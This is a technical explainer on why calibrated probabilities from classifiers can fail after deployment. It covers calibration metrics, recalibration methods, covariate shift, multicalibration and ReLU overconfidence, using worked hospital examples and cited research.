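# Why calibrated probabilities fail in deployed classifiers

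## What it means for a classifier's probabilities to be calibrated

A probabilistic classifier is a model that uses the recorded features of a case to estimate the probability of an outcome. Banks use such models to estimate whether a borrower will default, hospitals whether a patient has a disease, and email providers whether a message is spam. Decisions usually depend on these estimates. If a needless treatment does four times as much harm as a missed case, the rule that minimises expected harm is to treat only patients whose probability of disease exceeds 4/(4+1), or 80%, as Silva Filho, Song and colleagues explain in *Classifier Calibration* (2021). For this rule to work, about 80% of the patients who score 80% must turn out to be ill.

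A classifier with this property at every score is calibrated. Let X stand for the features of a case, let Y equal 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not, and let f(X) be the score. The classifier is calibrated when

E[Y | f(X) = a] = a

for every score a that it can return. The left-hand side is the average of Y among cases with the score a. Since Y is only ever 0 or 1, that average is simply the share of those cases in which the outcome occurs.

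Calibration describes groups of cases. A single patient with a score of 30% either has the disease or does not, and neither result proves the score wrong. Weather forecasters used the idea long before machine learning existed. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by probability. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so those forecasts were somewhat low.

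### Predicted and observed rates for 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to score 1,000 patients for a disease and later finds out which of them have it. To keep the arithmetic short, the classifier returns only four different scores.

| Score | Patients | Expected cases | Actual cases | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 60 | 15% | 5 points |
| 30% | 300 | 90 | 90 | 30% | 0 points |
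| 60% | 200 | 120 | 100 | 50% | 10 points |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 70 | 70% | 20 points |
| All | 1,000 | 340 | 320 | 32% | 2 points |

Only the 30% score is calibrated. Patients with a score of 10% have the disease more often than predicted, and patients with a score of 60% or 90% have it less often. Statisticians call this pattern overconfidence because the scores lie too close to 0 and 1.

A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis. The points of a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal. Here the point for the 10% score is a little above the diagonal, the point for 30% is on it, and the points for 60% and 90% are below it, with the 90% point further below. A line through all four is flatter than the diagonal, as is usual with overconfidence.

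The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It takes the gap in each bin of scores, weights it by the bin's share of the patients, and adds up the results:

0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.06

On average, a patient's score is 6 percentage points away from the observed rate in that patient's bin. Most real classifiers return far more than four distinct scores, so an analyst has to group nearby scores into bins and compare each bin's average score with its observed rate. The result depends on the grouping. With all 1,000 patients in a single bin, the ECE drops to 0.02 because the scores that are too low partly cancel the scores that are too high.

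The weights can also hide a large error in a small group. In *Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy*, a cancer model for patients with iron deficiency anaemia predicted a 30% risk where the observed risk was around 20%. But about 92% of the patients had predicted risks below 17.5%, where the model was well calibrated, so the overestimate would barely affect an average over all patients.

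### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For every possible threshold, the ROC curve plots the share of positive cases that the classifier correctly flags against the share of negative cases that it flags by mistake. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly drawn patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly drawn patient without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The hospital's classifier has an AUC of 0.72.

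A model can be calibrated without ranking patients well, or the reverse. A model that returns 32%, the overall rate of the disease (the base rate), for every patient is calibrated, because 32% of the patients with that score have the disease. Its ECE is 0, but its AUC is only 0.5 because every patient gets the same score. A model that returns 2% for every patient with the disease and 1% for every patient without it ranks them perfectly, so its AUC is 1. But its probabilities are useless as they stand, because a doctor who treats patients above a risk of 10% would treat nobody.

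Milder versions of this occur in practice. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham. On data from 2 million patients, NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk. At the customary treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 under QRISK2-2011.

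### Why the Brier score reflects both

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Lower is better. When a classifier returns a limited number of distinct scores, the Brier score splits exactly into two sums, in a form that *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) sets out:

Brier = Σ (n/N) (p − o)² + Σ (n/N) o (1 − o)

Each sum runs over the distinct scores, where p is the score, o the observed rate among the cases that received it, n the number of those cases and N the total number of cases. The left-hand sum is the calibration part, which is zero when every score matches its observed rate. The right-hand sum is the refinement part. It shrinks as the observed rates move towards 0 or 1, which happens when the scores separate positive from negative cases.

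| Model | AUC | ECE | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's classifier | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.007 | 0.185 | 0.192 |
| 32% for every patient | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.218 | 0.218 |
| 2% if ill, 1% if healthy | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.307 | 0 | 0.307 |

The hospital's classifier has the best Brier score of the three, although the base-rate model has better calibration and the perfect ranker has better discrimination. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor discrimination. A rule that replaces 2% with 100% and 1% with 0% turns the perfect ranker into a perfect classifier. No such rule helps the base-rate model, because it gives every patient the same score.

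### Four levels of calibration

People use "calibration" for several requirements, some stricter than others. *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016) arranges them in four levels, each of which implies the ones below it.

**Mean calibration** requires only that the average predicted probability equal the overall rate of the outcome. The hospital's classifier predicts 34% on average, 2 points above the observed 32%. The base-rate model passes this check even though it gives every case the same probability, so the check is not sufficient on its own.

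A classifier has **weak calibration** when its calibration slope is 1 and its calibration intercept is 0. To estimate these, an analyst converts each score p into its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fits a logistic regression of the actual outcomes on those log-odds. A slope below 1 means that the scores are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are not extreme enough. The analyst estimates the intercept with the slope held at 1, and a negative value means that the scores are too high on average. The hospital's table gives a slope of about 0.61 and an intercept of about −0.13.

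The surgical risk scores POSSUM and P-POSSUM use the same variables with different weights. They rank patients about equally well, but P-POSSUM has a better calibration slope. In *Perioperative risk scores*, Bedford, Redfern and colleagues (2024) report median AUCs of 0.82 for POSSUM and 0.81 for P-POSSUM, but slopes of 0.86 and 1.03.

**Moderate calibration** is the condition E[Y | f(X) = a] = a, and it is what "calibration" normally means without a qualifier. A good intercept and slope do not guarantee it. In one simulation, Van Calster and colleagues fitted a model that left out a strong interaction between two predictors. The intercept and slope were perfect on the development data, but a smooth calibration curve deviated from the diagonal. To estimate such a curve, they recommend at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it, compared with 100 of each for the intercept and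 slope.

**Strong calibration**, or pointwise calibration, requires the prediction to equal the true probability for every combination of feature values. Suppose the hospital's model uses age as a feature, and the 300 patients who scored 30% consist of 150 younger patients, 30 of them ill, and 150 older patients, 60 of them ill. The score is right for the 300 together but too high for the younger patients, whose rate is 20%, and too low for the older ones, whose rate is 40%. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) uses the term grouping for the information lost when a model compresses the features into one score. Separate scores of 20% and 40% would recover some of that information and lower the Brier score from 0.192 to 0.189.

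Strong calibration is very hard to achieve or even check. Van Calster and colleagues simulated patients with four predictors of three values each, which makes 81 combinations, and fitted a model of exactly the right form. With 10,000 patients for development and another 10,000 for validation, the predicted and observed event rates for these combinations still did not match. With 10 million patients in each set, they matched almost perfectly. Real models have many more features and may not have the right form. The team concluded that moderate calibration is the realistic goal.

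### The standard recalibration methods

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's scores to match observed rates. The analyst fits a map from old scores to new ones without changing the model. This requires labelled cases that were not used in training. A powerful model may separate its training cases perfectly, and a map fitted to those cases can then be badly wrong. Isotonic regression, for example, would return only 0s and 1s, as *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) explains.

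Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs, called logits, by a single number T before converting them into probabilities. (With a yes-or-no outcome, the logit is the log-odds of the score.) The analyst chooses the T that makes the held-out outcomes most likely. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, but the most probable class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found the method surprisingly effective. For a 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 classes, it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%. The paper's ECE compares the probability of the predicted class with how often that class is correct.

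Logistic scaling, or Platt scaling, multiplies the logit by one number, adds another, and converts the result back into a probability. Again the analyst picks the values that make the held-out outcomes most likely. The added constant lets the method raise or lower all the scores together, which temperature scaling cannot do. As long as the multiplier is positive, the ranking of the cases and the AUC stay the same.

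Isotonic regression assumes only that the outcome does not become rarer as the score rises. It fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error on the held-out cases. It never reverses the order of two cases, though it can give neighbouring scores the same probability. It can fit any rising shape, so with few cases it will also fit the noise.

Applied to the hospital's 1,000 patients, the methods give these new scores:

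| Old score | Observed rate | Temperature scaling (T = 1.4) | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 17% | 16% | 15% |
| 30% | 30% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 50% | 57% | 48% | 50% |
| 90% | 70% | 83% | 73% | 70% |

Temperature scaling does worst here because, with a yes-or-no outcome, it can only move all the scores towards 50% or all of them away from it. This makes the 30% score wrong, when it was already right. Isotonic regression matches the observed rates exactly, but it was fitted to those same rates, so confirming the match would require another sample of labelled patients.

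### The population behind the probabilities

Every rate in these tables belongs to some population of patients. Statisticians describe a population by the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, P(X, Y), which gives the probability of each combination of features and outcome. It factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y)

The joint distribution of patients' characteristics and disease status can be described in two equivalent ways. One combines how common each kind of patient is with how often that kind has the disease. The other combines how common the disease is with what patients look like with and without it. The expectation in the definition of calibration is an average over this distribution. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that their training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. Silva Filho and colleagues similarly limit their survey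 to classifiers that stay in the setting where they were calibrated, except for changes in how common each class is or how serious each kind of error is.

The support of the distribution is the set of inputs that the population can produce. A six-year-old is outside the support if the training data came from a hospital that admits only adults. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of the outcome given the input stays the same, as when a hospital begins to see older patients but the risk at each age does not change. Under label shift, the frequency of the outcome changes but the distribution of inputs within each outcome class stays the same, as when an outbreak makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms.

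## What a calibration test proves and what it leaves open

A calibration test's result also holds for future cases from a population, up to sampling error, if the test uses a random sample of labelled cases from that population and none of them were used in training. With 300 patients at a score of 30%, the observed rate is accurate to within about 5 percentage points, and with 30,000 it is accurate to within about half a point.

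*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) defines calibration by comparing the real population with a simulated one. The simulated patients have the same features as the real ones, but their illness is assigned at random, using the model's score as the probability. A patient with a score of 30% is therefore ill with probability 30%. The model is calibrated if and only if the pairs of score and outcome have the same distribution in both populations, which means that someone who sees only scores and outcomes cannot tell the populations apart.

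Calibration is enough for many decisions. Gopalan and Hu explain that someone who knows only a calibrated forecast should use the same threshold, and can expect the same loss, as if the forecast were the true probability.

The comparison uses only the scores, so it cannot show whether patients with very different risks share a score. It also gives the simulated patients the same features as the real ones, so it includes no patients from outside the population.

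### A change in the mix of patients

Suppose now that the risk differs more between the younger and older halves of the hospital's 300 patients with a score of 30%. Of the 150 people under 60 (group A), 15 (10%) have the disease. Of the 150 people aged 60 to 79 (group B), 75 (50%) have it. The score is still calibrated, because 90 of the 300 patients (30%) have the disease.

The hospital then begins to take patients from a retirement community, and group B grows to 80% of the patients with this score. The risk within each group stays the same. The observed rate is now

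0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42%

No individual's risk has changed. The score of 30% was the average of two risks that were equally common in the group, and they are no longer equally common. A doctor who treats only patients scored above 35% would treat no one in this group, although 42% of them are ill.

The hospital could not have predicted the failure from the original test. A second model that scores group A at 10% and group B at 50% would also have passed, and it would have stayed calibrated after the change. Two calibrated models can disagree. As Gopalan and Hu point out, one calibrated forecast can put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and another at 30%, because each averages over a different set of days.

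The second model has a better Brier score, but the score cannot show whether that model also gives the same probability to cases with different risks. The squared error may be high because the outcome is truly random or because it follows a pattern too complex for the model, and Gopalan and Hu note that the error alone is not enough to tell which.

### A group that the test could not include

Now suppose that the hospital has always sent patients aged 80 and over (group C) to a separate geriatric unit. Neither the training data nor the test data contain a single one. The unit closes, and these patients come to the hospital instead. The model still scores them, since most classifiers return a probability for any input, however unfamiliar. Some of them get a score of 30%, and they now make up 20% of all patients with that score. The other 80% are the original equal mix of groups A and B. If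 r is the risk in group C, the observed rate is

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × r = 24% + 0.2r

Since r can be anything from 0% to 100%, the observed rate can be anything from 24% to 44%.

When group B grew, the hospital could have worked out the effect from that group's rate in its old records. It has no such records for group C, and more data of the old kind would not help. To see why, imagine one world where nobody in group C has the disease and another where everybody in it does. The two worlds are otherwise identical, with the same younger patients, the same risks and the same rule that sends older patients elsewhere.

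The hospital's data contain only patients under 80, so every dataset it could collect is equally probable in both worlds. The same is true of anything the hospital computes from the data, including the trained model, its ECE, its AUC and the result of any significance test. For example, a test that raises an alarm in 5% of datasets in the first world also does so in 5% of datasets in the second. Adding more patients under 80 would not help, because each extra patient is also equally probable in both worlds.

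The true rate at the 30% score is 24% in the first world and 44% in the second, and the hospital has to make the same prediction in both. Its worst-case error is therefore at least 10 points, which it achieves by predicting 34%. The model's prediction of 30% is 6 points too high in the first world and 14 points too low in the second.

The argument works for any two values of r, not just the extremes in these two worlds. Only information from outside the old data can narrow the range. Suppose doctors are confident that, among patients with this score, risk never falls with age. Then the risk in group C is at least 50%, and the observed rate lies between 34% and 44%. The hospital can test that assumption against the old records for patients under 80, but not for anyone older. Alternatively, it could collect outcomes from group C. With 100 labelled patients, it would know the group's risk to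 within about 10 percentage points, and so the overall rate to within about 2.

### When calibration survives covariate shift

Both examples are cases of covariate shift, since the mix of patients changes but the risk for a patient with given features does not. It may therefore be surprising to read that calibration survives covariate shift. Van Amsterdam (2025), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves a theorem to this effect, but it has two conditions. For a patient with features x, let

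ξ(x) = |f(x) − P(Y = 1 | X = x)|

be the distance between the score and the true probability. The theorem assumes that P(Y | X) is the same in the training and test populations, and also that:

1. ξ(x) = 0 for every x that can occur in the training population.
2. Every x that can occur in the test population can also occur in the training population.

It concludes that the average of ξ is zero in the test population as well. The proof is short. Any patient in the test population has features that could have occurred in training, by the second condition, and so has an error of zero, by the first. An average of zeros is zero. (One line of the printed proof has the second condition backwards, but the argument works with the condition as the theorem states it.)

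The first condition is pointwise calibration. The paper's Definition 1 requires only a weaker property of a perfectly calibrated model, E[Y | f(X) = a] = a. Its main text states that a perfectly calibrated model remains so when the distribution of the features changes. That claim is false under Definition 1, and groups A and B are a counterexample. Among cases scored 30%, the observed rate is 30% before the change and 42% after it.

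This does not contradict the theorem, because ξ is 20 points for every patient in both groups, so the first condition fails. The average of ξ stays at 20 points after the change, while the gap between the score and the observed rate grows from 0 to 12 points. The score is 20 points too high for group A and 20 points too low for group B, and these errors cancel only when the groups are equally large. Van Amsterdam does add that average calibration will generally change if the miscalibration depends on the features.

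Group C violates the second condition. A model can be exactly right for every patient under 80 and still give older patients any score.

The first condition is hard to verify because we can observe only whether a patient is ill, not the patient's true probability of illness. Even with four predictors, Van Calster and colleagues saw a close match only with millions of simulated patients.

The evidence for the theorem comes from a setting where both conditions are easy to meet. Van Amsterdam simulated a model for a screening population with an average risk of about 9%, and it stayed calibrated in a general practice population with an average risk of about 33%. But the model's only feature was the log-odds of the true risk, and every risk between 0% and 100% could occur in both populations. The paper also uses a registry of real cardiovascular models, but it had no numerical measures of calibration,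 so this part of the theory remains untested on those models.

Whether a change counts as covariate shift also depends on what the hospital records. If it did not record age, the growth of group B would raise the disease rate among patients with identical recorded features. P(Y | X) would then change, and the theorem would not apply. The paper warns that shifts in variables missing from the model can cause miscalibration.

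### Reweighting the old data

A hospital that knows how its mix of patients has changed can correct for it without waiting for new outcomes. The method weights each old case by the density ratio

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

where p_old and p_new give the probability, or the density for continuous features, of the features x in each population. If P(Y | X) has not changed and the new population lies within the support of the old one, a weighted average over the old cases equals an ordinary average over the new ones.

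Among the patients with a score of 30%, group A's share falls from 50% to 20%, so each of its patients gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Group B's share rises from 50% to 80%, so each of its patients gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The 15 ill patients in group A now count as 6, and the 75 in group B count as 120. The weighted total is 126 ill patients out of 300, so recalibration would replace the score of 30% with 42%.

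With many features, analysts usually estimate the ratio indirectly, by training a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones using only the features. The classifier's probability that a case is old, e(x), is called the propensity score. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of old and new cases, the density ratio is (1 − e(x))/e(x). Kim, Kern and colleagues, in *Universal adaptability* (2022), point out that the analyst needs a fresh sample of unlabelled cases and a fresh propensity model for every new population.

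For group C, the ratio is 0.2/0, which is undefined. The old data contain no such patients to whom a weight could apply.

A very small denominator also causes trouble. Suppose the hospital did occasionally admit patients over 80, and they made up 1 in 1,000 of the old patients with this score. They are now inside the support, but each needs a weight of 200. Among 10,000 old patients with a score of 30%, about 10 would belong to group C, and those 10 would carry a fifth of the total weight. Changing one of their diagnoses would move the estimated rate by 2 points. A common measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 250, so the 10,000 patients give about as much precision as 250 equally weighted ones. In the example with groups A and B, 300 patients still have an effective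 sample size of about 220.

In a sample of only 1,000 old patients, there would be a 37% chance that nobody came from group C. The weighted average would then leave the group out, and the hospital could not tell from the sample whether the group had been rare or absent.

Kim and colleagues observed this instability in an experiment with surveys about voting in the 2014 US midterm elections. They compared 31,319 online interviews with 20,000 responses from higher-quality surveys, estimated the propensity score, and made the difference between the samples more extreme by raising the odds to increasingly high powers. Reweighting stayed nearly unbiased, but its estimates varied widely. Trimming the propensity scores reduced the variation but led to larger errors under extreme shifts.

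### Multicalibration

The best reply to the argument so far is that a model should pass a harder test. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires a model to be approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection of possibly overlapping groups. They had fairness in mind. A lender could give everyone in a poor community the community's low average probability of repayment. The scores would be calibrated for that community but would harm the members who were likely to repay.

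The collection may contain every group that a simple rule can define, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree. The training algorithm searches for a group in which the current scores are wrong on average, corrects them there, and repeats until it finds no more large errors. If the collection includes groups A and B, the model that gives everyone a score of 30% fails, and the algorithm pushes the two groups' scores towards 10% and 50%, after which growth in group B doesn't harm calibration.

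The collection of protected groups cannot include every possible group, because that would require perfect predictions, which a small sample cannot provide. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore protect only groups that make up at least a fraction γ of the population. Their first, rough bound on the number of labelled cases grows with 1/γ⁶, so halving the minimum group size multiplies the bound by 64. They also derive a better bound.

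Later work replaced groups with weights. In the version that Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, use, a model is multicalibrated for a class H of functions if

E[(Y − f(X)) h(X) | f(X)] = 0

for every h in H. A function that equals 1 inside a group and 0 outside it gives back calibration within the group. But h can also be a density ratio, and this connects multicalibration to covariate shift. Within the old population's support,

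E_new[Y − f(X) | f(X) = a] = E_old[w(X)(Y − f(X)) | f(X) = a] / E_old[w(X) | f(X) = a]

If w belongs to H, the numerator on the right is zero, so the model is calibrated in the new population too. The model that scores everyone at 30% fails this condition. With weights of 0.4 and 1.6, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.4 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, which is the 12-point gap between 30% and 42%.

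This condition is useful because the analyst does not need to know w in advance. A model that satisfies it for a large class of functions can be used on any new population whose density ratio is in that class.

### Universal adaptability

Kim and colleagues turned this idea into a guarantee. Suppose an analyst estimates the average outcome in a new population by averaging the model's predictions there. They call the model universally adaptable if, for any new population, the error of this estimate is at most slightly larger than the error of reweighting with the best propensity score in a chosen class. They prove that the extra error is at most α + Δ, where α is the largest weighted error that the model still makes on the old data, and Δ measures how far the propensity odds in the class are from the true ones, on average over the old cases.

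The guarantee covers only the overall average, or mean calibration, the lowest level in Van Calster and colleagues' hierarchy. The theorem also requires only a weaker form of multicalibration, often called multiaccuracy, which limits the weighted errors over the whole population but not at each score.

To test the method, Kim and colleagues used two US health surveys linked to death records. They trained on 20,050 people from the first survey, 27.7% of whom died within 15 years, and estimated mortality in the second, where 17.6% did. The table gives the size of the error in percentage points for four methods. The first method reuses the first survey's average for the group, and the second reweights the first survey with a single propensity model. The other two average the predictions of a random forest (a model built from many decision trees), one without multicalibration and one with it.

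| Group | True mortality | Old average | Reweighting | Random forest | Multicalibrated forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.6% | 10.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| White | 18.7% | 18.6 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Age 18 to 24 | 2.2% | 1.6 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Age 75 and over | 86.3% | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

Multicalibration halved the forest's overall error and removed most of its large error for the youngest adults, although the remaining error of 1.8 points is still large compared with the true rate of 2.2%. It made the forest worse for people aged 75 and over. These results are good evidence that one model can work for a different mix of people, but they don't show what happens when a group is missing from the first survey, because every group in the comparison was present in it.

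A newer theorem in *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) goes beyond the overall average and shows that multicalibration itself carries over to a new population. It requires the model's errors on the old data to be at most α for every product of a candidate density ratio and a function of interest, such as group membership. The model's errors for the functions of interest in the new population are then at most α plus a constant times the distance between the true density ratio and the nearest candidate.

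### What the function class has to contain

Both theorems therefore depend on a class of functions that can closely approximate the true density ratio. *Universal adaptability* defines its goal for any target population, but two later papers describe the scope more cautiously. *Multi-CATE* (2024) claims small bias within a broad class of unknown shifts, and *HappyMap* (2023) guarantees a good estimate when the ratio for the unseen population is in the class. *HappyMap* also notes that nobody can estimate that ratio at training time without a sample from the new population, so the analyst has to choose the class without knowing which shift will come.

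How well the correction works depends on the procedure used to search for errors. Kim and colleagues tried two in the voting experiment. Ridge regression, a linear method, kept the overall error low. Decision trees worked well when a tree had generated the shift, but left considerable errors when a logistic model had. In Ye and Li's simulations, which used nonlinear groups and shifts, trees helped much more than linear corrections. They suggest trees as the safer default when little is known about the shift. When they removed the group variables from the correction step and did not split the data by group, calibration barely improved with any method, because no procedure could tell the groups apart.

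Even with a suitable class of functions, the guarantee is weak for rare groups. If the weighted error is at most α for a function that equals 1 in a group and 0 elsewhere, the average error within the group is at most α divided by the group's share of the old population. With α = 0.005, the bound is 1 percentage point for a group that is half of the population, but 50 percentage points for a group that is 1% of it. There would be almost no guarantee for a new population drawn mainly from the rare group.

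For an absent group there is no bound at all. Ye and Li describe the new populations that their guarantee covers by the formula

p_new(x) = p_old(x) × h(x) / E_old[h(X)]

where h is a non-negative function in the class. Wherever p_old(x) is zero, p_new(x) is zero too, whatever the function. A richer class covers more ways of mixing the patients whom the hospital has already seen, but it never covers patients aged 80 and over.

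The error term Δ in the theorem by Kim and colleagues does not account for such patients either, because it is an average over old cases only. It can be zero for groups A and B while a fifth of the new patients with a score of 30% come from group C. The reweighting identity behind the theorem holds only within the support of the old data, so the guarantee does not apply here. Suppose the hospital's model is perfectly multicalibrated for everyone under 80, with scores of 10% for group A and 50% for group B, and gives group C a score of 30%. The average prediction for this mix of patients is still 30%, but the true rate can be anything from 24% to 44%.

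## Inputs unlike anything in the training data

Group C differed from the hospital's earlier patients only in age, but other unfamiliar inputs look different from the training data. A hospital that trained a chest X-ray classifier on images from one scanner may buy another that produces stronger contrast. The new images still show healthy or diseased lungs, so each has a correct label, and the hospital can check the probabilities once it has collected enough labels. But if someone uploads a knee X-ray to a classifier that chooses between pneumonia, tuberculosis and healthy lungs, none of the labels applies, so the classifier cannot divide 100% among them correctly.

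In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measure accuracy and calibration on altered images of known classes. For images that belong to no known class, they measure only how evenly the model spreads its probabilities. An even spread is a useful warning, but the probabilities still aren't calibrated. For example, if a model gives images of knees a 33% probability of pneumonia, that probability is wrong because none of them shows pneumonia.

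A model's confidence is the highest probability it assigns to any class. The ECE values below measure the gap between confidence and how often the predicted class is correct, as in the work of Guo and colleagues, and are given here on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Why a network can be almost certain far from its data

Many neural networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that such networks become almost certain about nearly any input that is extreme enough.

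The proof starts from the shape of the function. A ReLU network combines weighted sums with a function made of two straight pieces, so its outputs also consist of straight pieces. The space of inputs divides into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries. Inside each region, the logit of class k is

f_k(x) = v_k · x + a_k

where v_k is a list of weights and a_k is a constant. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

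P(k | x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_r exp(f_r(x)) = 1 / (1 + Σ_{r≠k} exp(−[f_k(x) − f_r(x)]))

The right-hand form shows that only the differences between logits matter.

Now multiply an input x by a growing number α. The points αx lie on a straight ray. Each region is convex, so a ray that has left a region cannot re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them forever. From there on, the difference between two logits is

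f_k(αx) − f_r(αx) = α(v_k − v_r) · x + (a_k − a_r)

Let k be the class with the largest v_k · x. Unless another class ties with k, its lead over every other class grows without limit. The other classes' exponentials in the softmax then shrink to zero relative to k's, and the probability of k tends to 1. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights within a region, so ties occur only in a negligible set of directions.

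Suppose a network predicts a disease from one blood marker, and the readings in its training data are between 0 and 2. For a reading x above 1, the network's log-odds for the disease are 0.5x − 1.35. The laboratory then buys a machine that reports the marker in different units, so the readings are many times higher.

| Reading | Log-odds | Probability | Probability with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.85 | 30% | 40% |
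| 5 | 1.15 | 76% | 64% |
| 10 | 3.65 | 97% | 86% |
| 20 | 8.65 | 99.98% | 98.7% |
| 40 | 18.65 | over 99.9999% | 99.99% |

If the new machine reports 20 for a patient whose reading used to be 1, the prediction rises from 30% to 99.98%, although nothing about the patient has changed.

Temperature scaling does not prevent high confidence on inputs unlike the training data. Dividing the logits by a fixed T also divides their differences by T, but those differences still grow without limit as the reading rises. With T = 2, the reading only has to be about twice as high to produce the same confidence. Hein and colleagues add that rejecting low-confidence predictions does not help either, because these inputs have high confidence.

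The theorem applies only when inputs can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. It also does not cover some types of classifier, such as radial basis function networks, in which each logit is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²), one for each training case x_i. Far from all the training cases, every term is close to zero, so each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K, or 50% for a yes-or-no outcome. This avoids false certainty, but there is no reason to expect that half of the patients with such inputs are ill.

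For images, Hein and colleagues propose adding noise pictures to the training data and penalising high confidence on them. Their stronger version searches near each noise picture for the point of highest confidence and applies the penalty there. This reduced confidence on noise and on images from unrelated tasks, with a similar error rate on the original task. A threshold on confidence can then separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes. However, the training covers only the kind of noise the analyst chose. The trained model is also a ReLU network, so the theorem still applies wherever inputs have no upper limit.

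### Calibration on altered images

Ovadia and colleagues tested image classifiers on 16 kinds of distortion, including blur, at five strengths each. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on undistorted and slightly distorted images, but the ECE rose significantly as distortion increased. Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several separately trained networks, did better under strong distortion. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks.

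Calibration was less fragile in newer networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models from 16 families. In some recent families, calibration worsened so slowly as images became less like the training data that the loss of accuracy was probably the bigger practical problem. The architectures that were best calibrated on familiar images also tended to be best calibrated on unfamiliar ones.

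Much of this research relied on artificial distortions. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, instead used eight tasks with realistic changes and trained 420 models.

| Dataset | Classes | What changes in the test images |
|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 17 | Different subgroups within each class |
| Entity30 | 30 | Different subgroups within each class |
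| CameLyon | 2 | Tissue slides from other hospitals, with different staining |
| CXR | 2 | Chest X-rays from another source, with different scanners and patients |
| RETINA | 5 | Eye photographs from other countries and cameras |
| EMBED | 4 | Mammograms from other scanners |
| iCam | 182 | Wildlife photographs from other locations |
| DomainNet | 345 | Drawings, paintings and clip art instead of photographs |

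The team compared ordinary training with four alternatives that discourage overconfidence. Label smoothing, for example, lowers the target probability of the correct class, from 100% to 97.5% when there are two classes. Entropy regularisation rewards the model for spreading its probabilities more evenly. Without recalibration, combining these two methods gave the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks and halved the ECE of ordinary training on Living17 and Entity30. But after recalibration, no alternative consistently beat ordinary training.

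The recalibration methods included temperature scaling, isotonic regression, a hybrid of the two, and an energy-based method that chooses a separate temperature for each image. The energy-based method also uses a small set of outlier images unrelated to the task. To find out whether the outliers or the per-image temperatures mattered, Roschewitz and colleagues gave the other methods the same outliers, which were pictures of textures. They added about one texture for every ten ordinary calibration images and labelled each texture with equal probabilities for all classes.

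The textures improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, including the medical ones, whose images look nothing like textures. When every method used them, the differences between methods were no longer statistically significant. Plain temperature scaling with textures was at least as good as the energy-based method.

Unrelated pictures can help with temperature scaling because their labels spread probability evenly across the classes. Fitting to these labels raises T, which lowers the model's confidence on every image. Suppose a two-class model is 90% confident on images from a familiar scanner and is right 90% of the time. On images from a new scanner, it is just as confident but right only 75% of the time. If the unrelated pictures raise T from 1 to 1.4, confidence falls to 83% on both sets. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 15 to 8 points for the new scanner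 but grows from 0 to 7 points for the familiar one.

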